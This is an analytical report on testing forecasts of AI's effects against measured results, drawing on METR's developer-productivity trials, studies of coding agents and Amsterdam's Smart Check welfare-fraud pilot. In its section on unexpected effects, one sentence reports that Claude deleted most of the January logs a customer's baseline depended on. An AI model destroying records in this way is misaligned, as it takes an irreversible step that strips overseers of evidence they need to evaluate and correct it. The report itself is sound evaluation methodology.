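The examples also leave out the size of the expected effect. In another example, civil servants use a language model to summarise documents for ministerial briefings, and the theory of change lists a "change" in the time they spend and the quality of the summaries, without giving a direction. In the invented trial, a briefing takes 3 hours 15 minutes with the model and 4 hours 55 minutes without it, while quality scores are 80% and 81%. Without a forecast, the department can't tell whether saving a third of the time is as much as it had hoped. The evaluators would also need a forecast to decide how many people to include in the trial.

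### A baseline record for the accounts office

A theory of change identifies the effects that matter and the reasons to expect them. A Reward Report adds a review schedule, triggers and a log of changes. Combining the two and including numbers produces a record that later results can contradict.

Suppose the accounts office has moved its model ahead of the midnight payment run and writes, "The model should improve payment accuracy, and the team will monitor its performance." Almost no result could prove this entry wrong. The middle column of the table gives a version that could be proved wrong, and the last column adds a possible side effect.

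| Field | Intended effect | Unwanted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Clerks correct more mistakes before the office pays | Clerks hold up correct invoices, so suppliers wait longer for their money |
| Measure | Share of payments with a mistake, according to an auditor who cannot see the flags | Share of correct invoices that the office pays late |
| Population | A random 2,000 payments per office per quarter | All invoices that needed no correction |
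| Comparison | Change since the previous quarter, minus the change at the sister office without the model | The same |
| Expected value and range | A fall of 5 points (3 to 7) | A rise of 0.5 points (0 to 1) |
| Date of review | 15 July, for April to June | 15 July, with an interim check each month |
| Value that triggers action | A fall of less than 3 points | A rise of more than 1 point |
| Who acts | The head of payments finds the broken step and decides whether to keep the model | The payments manager stops clerks from holding invoices on a flag alone |

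The population field would have prevented the mistake in the grant example because it sets the percentage's denominator in advance. The last field would have helped in California, where officials saw the diesel figures fall but nobody had the job of responding.

The trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose the model works exactly as forecast, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% while the sister office stays at 10%. With 2,000 audited payments from each office in each quarter, the standard error of the comparison is

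√((0.1 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2,000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points. The measured fall would then come out below 3 points about one time in eighteen. With only 500 payments in each sample, it would do so about one time in five, and the head of payments would often be looking for a fault that didn't exist.

The office could instead show clerks the flags on a random half of its own invoices. Frontier Economics suggests a version of this for the grant scheme and warns that switching between two ways of working could confuse the officers. A worse problem at the accounts office is that if clerks spend their mornings on flagged invoices, they have less time for the rest. Mistakes in the comparison half would then rise, making the model look better than it is. Comparing with the sister office avoids this.

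If the July figure is only 2 points, the office can use the chain to look for the reason, checking whether the flags arrived in time, whether clerks read them and whether they were right. It then logs the result, the explanation and any change to the model, with a new forecast for the next quarter. It should leave the old forecast in place so that nobody can later adjust it to fit the result.

### Effects nobody foresaw, and targets people game

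A record can list only the effects that someone has thought of. In California, the designers didn't expect diesel vehicles to end up in Emeryville. A pre-mortem with local drivers might have raised the possibility, but no meeting will predict every effect. Both formats therefore need a way to pick up unexpected effects. A Reward Report can name a group with the power to demand an audit. Frontier Economics recommends *outcome harvesting*, in which evaluators collect evidence of any change and work backwards to find out whether the AI system contributed. This can catch effects that nobody predicted, but it can't measure their size precisely.

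Unexpected effects also lack a baseline unless somebody happens to have kept the data. In another of Frontier Economics' invented cases, the National Health Service has given all family doctors in England an AI system that warns them when a patient's chronic lung disease may be about to flare up. Evaluators arrive a year later, too late to run a randomised trial, but 300 practices had used the system a year before the others. The evaluators use routine records to compare those practices' patients with similar patients elsewhere, and find that hospital admissions fell by an extra 10%. They can do this because hospitals already count admissions, but the records might not show it if the system had also made patients more anxious. Keeping raw logs and old versions of a model is a cheap precaution. OpenAI could run its new mental health tests on an old model because it had kept the model. Claude,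 however, had deleted most of the January logs that would have extended one customer's baseline.

The other objection is that people game written targets. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* lists this among the risks of reinforcement learning as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Clerks at the accounts office could reach their error target by holding every doubtful invoice. Recording late payments alongside errors would expose this, and the findings of an auditor who can't see the flags are harder to influence than the clerks' own reports. Reward Reports include a similar safeguard, a list of measures that designers watch but keep out of the reward. OpenAI lacked that separation in April 2025, when it used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help judge it.

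Teams can game the forecast too. A manager who expects blame for missing it can forecast a fall of only 1 point and easily beat it. HM Treasury gives learning and accountability as the two main purposes of evaluation and says they can be hard to balance. A forecast is most useful for learning when it is the team's honest best guess, which the team is less likely to give if its budget depends on the answer. The accounts office could have the team write the expected value and someone outside the team set the value that triggers action.

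## Forecast and measured effects of AI on software developers' speed

The accounts office's baseline record depends on its team's best guess. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested how accurate such guesses are. It had software developers predict how much time AI would save them on their own work, and then time the work. The developers expected to finish sooner with AI, but they took longer when they used it.

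### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

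Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecast, METR ran a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

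After finishing a task, developers submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges it into the project. Developers reported how long they worked before and after this review, and METR added the two times. Self-reported times can be wrong, so METR also compared them with screen recordings. On the same tasks, AI increased working time by 24% according to the developers' reports and 25% according to the recordings.

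Earlier field studies mostly counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts even when developers get no more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is noise. The effect of AI on completion time is e^β − 1. A β of about 0.174 gives an increase of 19%. The plain averages differ by 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the F term corrects for that.

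### What people expected and what happened

METR also asked 88 outside experts to predict the result from a detailed description of the study, and offered to pay them more for better predictions.

| Forecast or result | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before each coin flip | −24% | 76 minutes |
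| Developers, after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

According to METR (2026), the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% more time. On the logarithmic scale, the developers' forecast of a 24% time saving is more than five standard errors from the result, while an effect of zero is about two away. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the forecast than for a slowdown. It included only 16 developers, too few to show how widely the effect varies from person to person.

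The experts had some reason for optimism, because earlier trials had found large time savings. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on a set task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. An earlier study found that AI cut the time developers took to build a very basic web server by 56%. Neither study tested people on projects they had known for years.

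The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make, and their estimate of it hardly changed after they had done the work.

Developers may misjudge AI's effect on their speed partly because they never see both times for the same task. Suppose a developer forecasts that a task will take 80 minutes without AI and 60 with it, then takes 70 minutes with it. The developer may reasonably conclude that AI saved 10 minutes. But if the task would have taken 59 minutes by hand, AI added 11 minutes. Randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI can show the average effect, though not the effect on any single task.

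METR could detect the error because the developers made their forecasts in minutes and recorded them before the coin flip, and because each forecast was for the same task as the result. If the developers had predicted only that AI would make them more productive, most would presumably have reported that the forecast came true.

### Why benchmark scores had not settled the question

By early 2025, AI models were doing well on coding benchmarks. Benchmark tasks usually include all the information a model needs, and software scores the answers. A developer on a mature project also has to satisfy a reviewer, follow the project's conventions and avoid breaking things that no test covers.

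Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence of this gap from some of the same projects. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a change correctly, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer would send back such a change even though it would pass an automatic test of the core function.

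The screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would together take roughly 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, not counting time spent writing prompts.

Some of the standards were unwritten. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, which the model had no way of knowing about. Much stronger models still fall short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including two at the top of its capabilities index.

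### METR's candidate explanations

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide about the other ten.

| Likely cause | Evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers overrated AI and used it too much | They expected a 24% saving and later believed in a 20% one | May explain why they kept using AI, but not why it cost them time |
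| They knew their projects very well | AI slowed them more on tasks they had rated as familiar | Ratings exist only for the later half of the tasks |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers reported stray edits and failed changes in big files | METR recruited only from large projects |
| AI output was unreliable | Developers accepted under 44% of it, and 56% of them often made major changes to it | Doesn't show how much of the 19% it explains |
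| AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers described examples | Comes only from the developers' own accounts |

The trial was too small to separate these causes, and Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative. For example, one survey correction changed the result for developers with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor. At first, the only developer known to be in this group appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others needed more practice. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported a mistake in their survey answer and said they had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. With both developers included, the group's estimated gain is roughly zero.

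After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some found the work easier with AI and may have been willing to take longer in exchange. If so, AI gave them a benefit that measuring time doesn't capture.

The evidence against some other explanations is better. Developers mostly used the best models then available, and they broke the ban on AI in only 3 of 54 recorded tasks. Developers who completed every assigned task had a similar slowdown (21%).

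The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March of that year, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. METR (2025) worried that people would conclude that AI tools are generally not useful. By April 2026, METR was reporting early evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The figure therefore doesn't show how much today's tools help or hinder, even for the same developers.

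### How the comparison group eroded

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the results were unreliable and that METR would change its method.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
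|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the 10 developers who came back may differ from the 6 who didn't.

Developers had grown used to AI, and more of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

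When developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts five of them to 90 minutes and the other five to 40, saving 35% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining seven would take 700 minutes without AI and 530 with it, a saving of only 24%. Fair coin flips don't correct this, because the tasks that enter the trial are no longer typical.

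Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the finished tasks without AI are shorter than average, which again makes AI look worse. Agents made time harder to measure, because developers would work on something else while waiting, and it wasn't clear how to count those minutes. The resulting error could make AI look either better or worse.

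METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This conclusion seems right, but it relies partly on the developers' sense of which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt their judgement of AI's benefits. The second trial can't show how much of the speed-up the estimates missed.

As remedies, METR considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments or giving everyone the same task. It also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks, which would stop developers from choosing between tasks but increase refusals.

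METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a different solution, in which everyone has AI. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Few people have a reason to refuse such a trial, but it compares only the two models, so it can't show how much faster either is than working without AI. It also covers only one task.

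### Company-wide measurements in 2026

Other researchers have used company records, which cover far more people but without random assignment. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, after the company began offering them Claude Code and a similar agent from GitHub. They estimate that engineers who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, so some may have tried one because they had more code to write. They also already had other AI tools, so the 24% is an estimate of what agents add to those tools.

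A merged pull request is not yet finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms to follow work until it was put into use. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI early with changes at firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of work items that firms completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

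Chen and Stratton found a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The data are consistent with agents raising finished work by several percent, but a firm's forecast of 30% more software from 30% more code would have been far too high.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) also shows why a comparison group matters. After 669 developers started working with agents, their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers on projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. A before-and-after study without that comparison would probably have attributed it to the agents. The wider trends could still include AI use that leaves no trace in public records. Murphy-Hill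 and colleagues point out that studies of public projects can't reliably distinguish people who don't use AI from people whose use is invisible. Observational studies can therefore lose their comparison group too, with less warning than METR had.

A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and for about two and a half weeks developers mostly went back to Opus 4.8. The rate at which they merged work barely changed, according to a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, summarised in Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). This appears to conflict with the speed-up of 1.8 times in METR's pilot. The older models in the two comparisons differ, but both results could hold even for the same pair of models, because a better model may shorten one demanding task considerably while reviewers go on merging at their usual pace. Hua's data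 also cover a short period and do not show whether the merged work became easier.

### Forecasts need a measure as well as a number

A forecast of how much AI will help can be right on one measure and wrong on another. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose AI doesn't speed up a developer's usual bug fixes, but lets the developer build a chart in one hour instead of ten. Without AI, nobody would spend ten hours on the chart, because it is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work. AI then gives no speedup on old tasks, a tenfold speedup on the new task, and twice the usual value from the hour spent on the chart.

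Anthropic reports that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. A forecast that output would rise eightfold would have been accurate for code but could have overstated the gain in research by a factor of four.

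A forecast percentage can also mislead if it's unclear whether it refers to time or speed. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 50%, speed rises by 100%. A manager who forecasts "50% faster" may mean that a 100-minute task will take 50 minutes, or that it will take 67.

In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR can repeat the survey in March 2027 to check this forecast, but without a separate measure of value it would only be comparing opinions with earlier opinions.

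## Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applicants. Misjudging such a model's effects can harm the applicants, whereas the developers in METR's study who misjudged how AI would affect their work lost some of their own time. The city recorded what Smart Check should achieve, tested it for bias, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and ended the pilot the same year.

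The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. The city gave them its code and documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

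Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff could see what raised a score. A score above 0.56 marked the application as "investigation-worthy", meaning it might contain fraud or a serious mistake.

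A flag sent the application to the enforcement department but did not itself reject it. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and an investigation can delay money that people need to live on.

### What the city expected

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it did investigate. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform the caseworkers who normally choose which applications to investigate.

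The city made stronger claims in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which tells the public about the model. It stated that Smart Check could select applications better than staff and treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. As a result, the city said, applicants would face fewer needless investigations. It also promised to monitor the model closely during the pilot.

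These statements relied on tests run before anyone used the model on live cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. One city document also forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection. The savings figure could have proved wrong, but "up to 125" fits any result from 0 to 125. The main aim was to reduce the number of investigations, but the published accounts don't give the size of the expected reduction.

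The city did measure a baseline for bias, which is rare. It checked its caseworkers' past decisions and found that the caseworkers had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

### Training and reweighting

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which had two weaknesses as training data. Staff had decided what counted as investigation-worthy, and the city admitted that their judgments were partly subjective. Staff had also chosen whom to investigate, so the cases did not represent applicants in general. More than half of the cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with.

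The city then ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

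To correct this, the city used *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A model could learn to treat anything associated with a non-Western nationality as a sign of risk. If each investigation-worthy Western applicant counts as 1.25 cases and each of the other Western applicants as 0.83, the weighted total is about 50 of each. Reversing the weights for the non-Western group gives the same totals, so the weighted data no longer associate nationality with being investigation-worthy.

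After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The city had corrected only for nationality.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

Whether a model is biased depends on how one counts its mistakes. A *confusion matrix* sorts cases by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. Lighthouse Reports gives percentages for the original model, before reweighting, which imply these counts for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

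| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and investigation-worthy | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not investigation-worthy (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but investigation-worthy | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not investigation-worthy | 393 | 226 |

At least four measures of fairness follow from these counts.

| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
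| Flag rate | All flags by all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | False positives by all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | False positives by everyone who is not investigation-worthy | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | False positives by all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant is more often a mistake.

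The city chose the false positive share, which is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. For Dutch applicants it is 34.58% × 39.60% ≈ 13.70%, and for non-Dutch applicants 53.04% × 33.33% ≈ 17.68%. The non-Dutch share is 1.29 times the Dutch share, which is the "about 30% more likely" figure from the first test. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that all groups should bear that burden equally. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on efficiency.

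*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) recommends the same measure for interventions that can hurt people, if the concern is for everyone in a group, whatever their actual outcome. The measure is also practical because staff can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to find out how many unflagged applications were sound.

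But equal shares would not protect people who had done nothing wrong equally. In the counts above, 530 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were not investigation-worthy. If the model wrongly flagged 137 people in each group, it would flag 26% of those Dutch applicants and 34% of those non-Dutch applicants. The gap would shrink if few people in either group were investigation-worthy, as is probably true of ordinary applications. If 95% of one group and 92% of the other were not investigation-worthy, the two measures would nearly agree.

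### When fairness measures must conflict

The *base rate* is the share of a group that really is investigation-worthy. In the counts above, it is 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, according to labels that may be biased. Lighthouse Reports argues that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will always increase the gap on some other measure, but the algebra supports a narrower claim.

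Let *p* be a group's base rate and let *sensitivity* be the share of its investigation-worthy cases that the model flags. Then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × sensitivity

Two groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and sensitivity all at once, unless every flag is right or every flag is wrong. They also cannot have the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and flag rate all at once, unless every flag is right.

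Suppose a model handles two groups of 1,000 people, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second warrant investigation. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the people who warrant investigation and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In the first group it makes 60 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 60% of its flags are wrong. In the second it makes 120 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so 40% are wrong. The designers could raise the second group's share of wrong flags to 60% without changing its false positive rate, but the model would then find only 53 of that group's 200 cases. They can equalize any two of the share of cases found, the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong, but the third will then differ between the groups.

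The city's own measure, the false positive share, does not conflict with the false discovery rate in this way. It is the flag rate times the false discovery rate, so all three can be equal across groups whatever the base rates are. Smart Check would have made them equal by flagging 34.58% of non-Dutch applicants and being wrong about 39.60% of those it flagged. It would then have flagged 35% of the investigation-worthy people in that group and 34% of the others, which is hardly better than drawing names at random.

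So a larger gap in false discovery rates was not a mathematically necessary result of reweighting the data, but closing both gaps could have made the model almost useless for one group. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates did grow substantially.

Correcting the bias against one group can also harm another, although this is not mathematically inevitable. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city had not checked this, because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

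### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Aim | Result, according to Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | More investigations |
| A larger share of investigations that find a problem | Hardly any change from the caseworkers |
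| No bias against vulnerable groups | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

The biases had mostly reversed. In the first test, the original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often.

The city's final evaluation was apparently more favourable. According to a project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. This contradicts Lighthouse Reports on performance. The two accounts might use different measures, since a model that flags more people can wrongly flag more of them even if a smaller share of its flags are wrong. Lighthouse's account is the better evidence because it draws on the city's own totals, while the project page gives no figures.

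An inconclusive bias analysis is plausible for a pilot of this size. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men and 36.6% of women, again a 22% relative difference, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as this one only about one time in 200. "22% more likely" is therefore not enough to judge the result. With the lower error rates, detecting the difference with 80% power would require about 3,200 women and 3,200 men, or four pilots of the same size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue testing for about 12 months, which would have been roughly long enough.

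Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021–22. The city had also found that its caseworkers, like the model in the pilot, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so perhaps staff judged applications from these groups differently when they decided which of the model's flags were mistaken. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart or to rule out chance.

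### The change in base rate

The increase in investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, but far fewer of the applicants it then assessed were. After such a change, a model can be wrong much more often even if it distinguishes the two kinds of case just as well as before.

Suppose a model finds 60% of investigation-worthy applications and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. For 1,000 applications:

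| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy applications | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 42 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 13% |

The 7% is the share of people that caseworkers flagged, used as a stand-in because nobody measured the true rate. The real fall was probably smaller, since the model's flags in the pilot were correct about as often as the caseworkers'. But the example shows how the number of investigations could rise, because the model flags 321 people per 1,000, while caseworkers flagged about 70.

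The change in base rate also changes what a score means. If half of all applications are worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application is one of them, the odds are 0.56 to 0.44. When the base rate falls to 7%, the prior odds fall from 1 to about 0.075, and the same application has only about a 9% chance. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data and that only the base rate changed.

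Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have fixed this by raising it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but not necessarily improved detection. If it cut the model's sensitivity to 30% and its false positive rate to 5%, the model would flag about 68 people per 1,000, close to the caseworkers' number. About 31% of those flags would be right, but the model would miss 49 of the 70 applications that warranted investigation. The caseworkers' accuracy would not be hard to beat, since more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

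The city could have caught this problem without risk to anyone. It had a year of ordinary applications from 2021–22, so it could have run the final model on them and compared the share the model flagged with the 7% that caseworkers flagged. This check would have needed no new investigations and no information about who was at fault.

### Switching off the old process

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same weeks to compare with the model's. Amsterdam removed its comparison group by running the pilot this way, whereas METR lost much of its comparison group because developers refused to work without AI.

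The city could still compare the pilot with its caseworkers' earlier record. But if more women than usual applied in the summer of 2023 with complicated but valid paperwork, caseworkers might also have wrongly flagged more of them, perhaps even more than the model did. The earlier record could not show this. The reversed bias is therefore evidence that the model fell short of the city's standard, but not that it was more biased than caseworkers would have been with the same applicants.

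Pulitzer Center's account differs on this point. It describes the pilot as starting with a limited set of applicants whose paperwork a person would also review, so people may have made some decisions in parallel with the model early on. The register also describes a human check, but only after the model had flagged an application. Checking flagged applications can reveal the model's false positives, but not whom a caseworker would have picked without the model.

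The arrangement also made missed cases harder to count. Staff could still refer applications the model had not flagged, but nobody systematically investigated a sample of them.

The city could have kept comparing the model with caseworkers in two ways. In a *shadow run*, the model scores live applications but staff don't see the scores, and caseworkers still choose whom to investigate. Experts then re-examine the applications that the model or the caseworkers flagged, without consequences for the applicants, as they had done for the model's flags in the first test. The city could also have randomly assigned half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers. With 800 applications each, caseworkers would have flagged only about 56 people, giving a rough estimate of how often their flags were right, but both groups would have covered the same months and the same kinds of applicant.

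### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The council endorsed the decision the following April. Groot Wassink later said that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias.

The city had criteria for judging the pilot but apparently attached no numbers to them. Staff would ask whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it detected problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot can provide that certainty, because even a larger one can only narrow the range of bias that remains plausible.

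The city's own handbook had advised teams to set bias thresholds that determine what policymakers should do. Its example was a rule from US law that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. The rule concerns selection and not errors, but it shows how much the choice of threshold matters. If the rule were applied to wrong flags, the original model would have failed, because the Dutch share was only 77% of the non-Dutch share. The pilot's result for men and women would have narrowly passed, at 82%. Passing would not have meant the city should continue, since the model had also missed its other aims. But if the city had agreed on a limit and a minimum number of cases beforehand, everyone would have known which results would end the pilot and which would justify extending it.

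While the pilot's future was still open, the city's audit office advised the city's executive to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that its algorithms are free of bias. The executive accepted the advice in City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply dated 10 October, and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check before then.

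One view is that the method worked, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results against its aims and withdrew it before the harm could spread. De Koning had valued the project because the city meant to find out whether the model worked and to stop if it did not. This view has a good deal of support, since many agencies never test for bias, and Amsterdam abandoned a project on which it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

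The city then returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision, although the city didn't treat it as one. In 2024 the city planned to learn more about its staff's bias by adding random checks to the checks that staff make when something looks suspicious. City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council, describes the plan. Random checks would also have helped Smart Check, because they give an estimate of the true base rate and reveal problems in applications that nobody suspected.

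The people the model would have screened had opposed it long before the pilot. The Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about it in the autumn of 2021. The council's objections led the designers to drop age and other variables. In March 2022 the council told the city to end the experiment, arguing that the experiment threatened citizens' fundamental rights and that using the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

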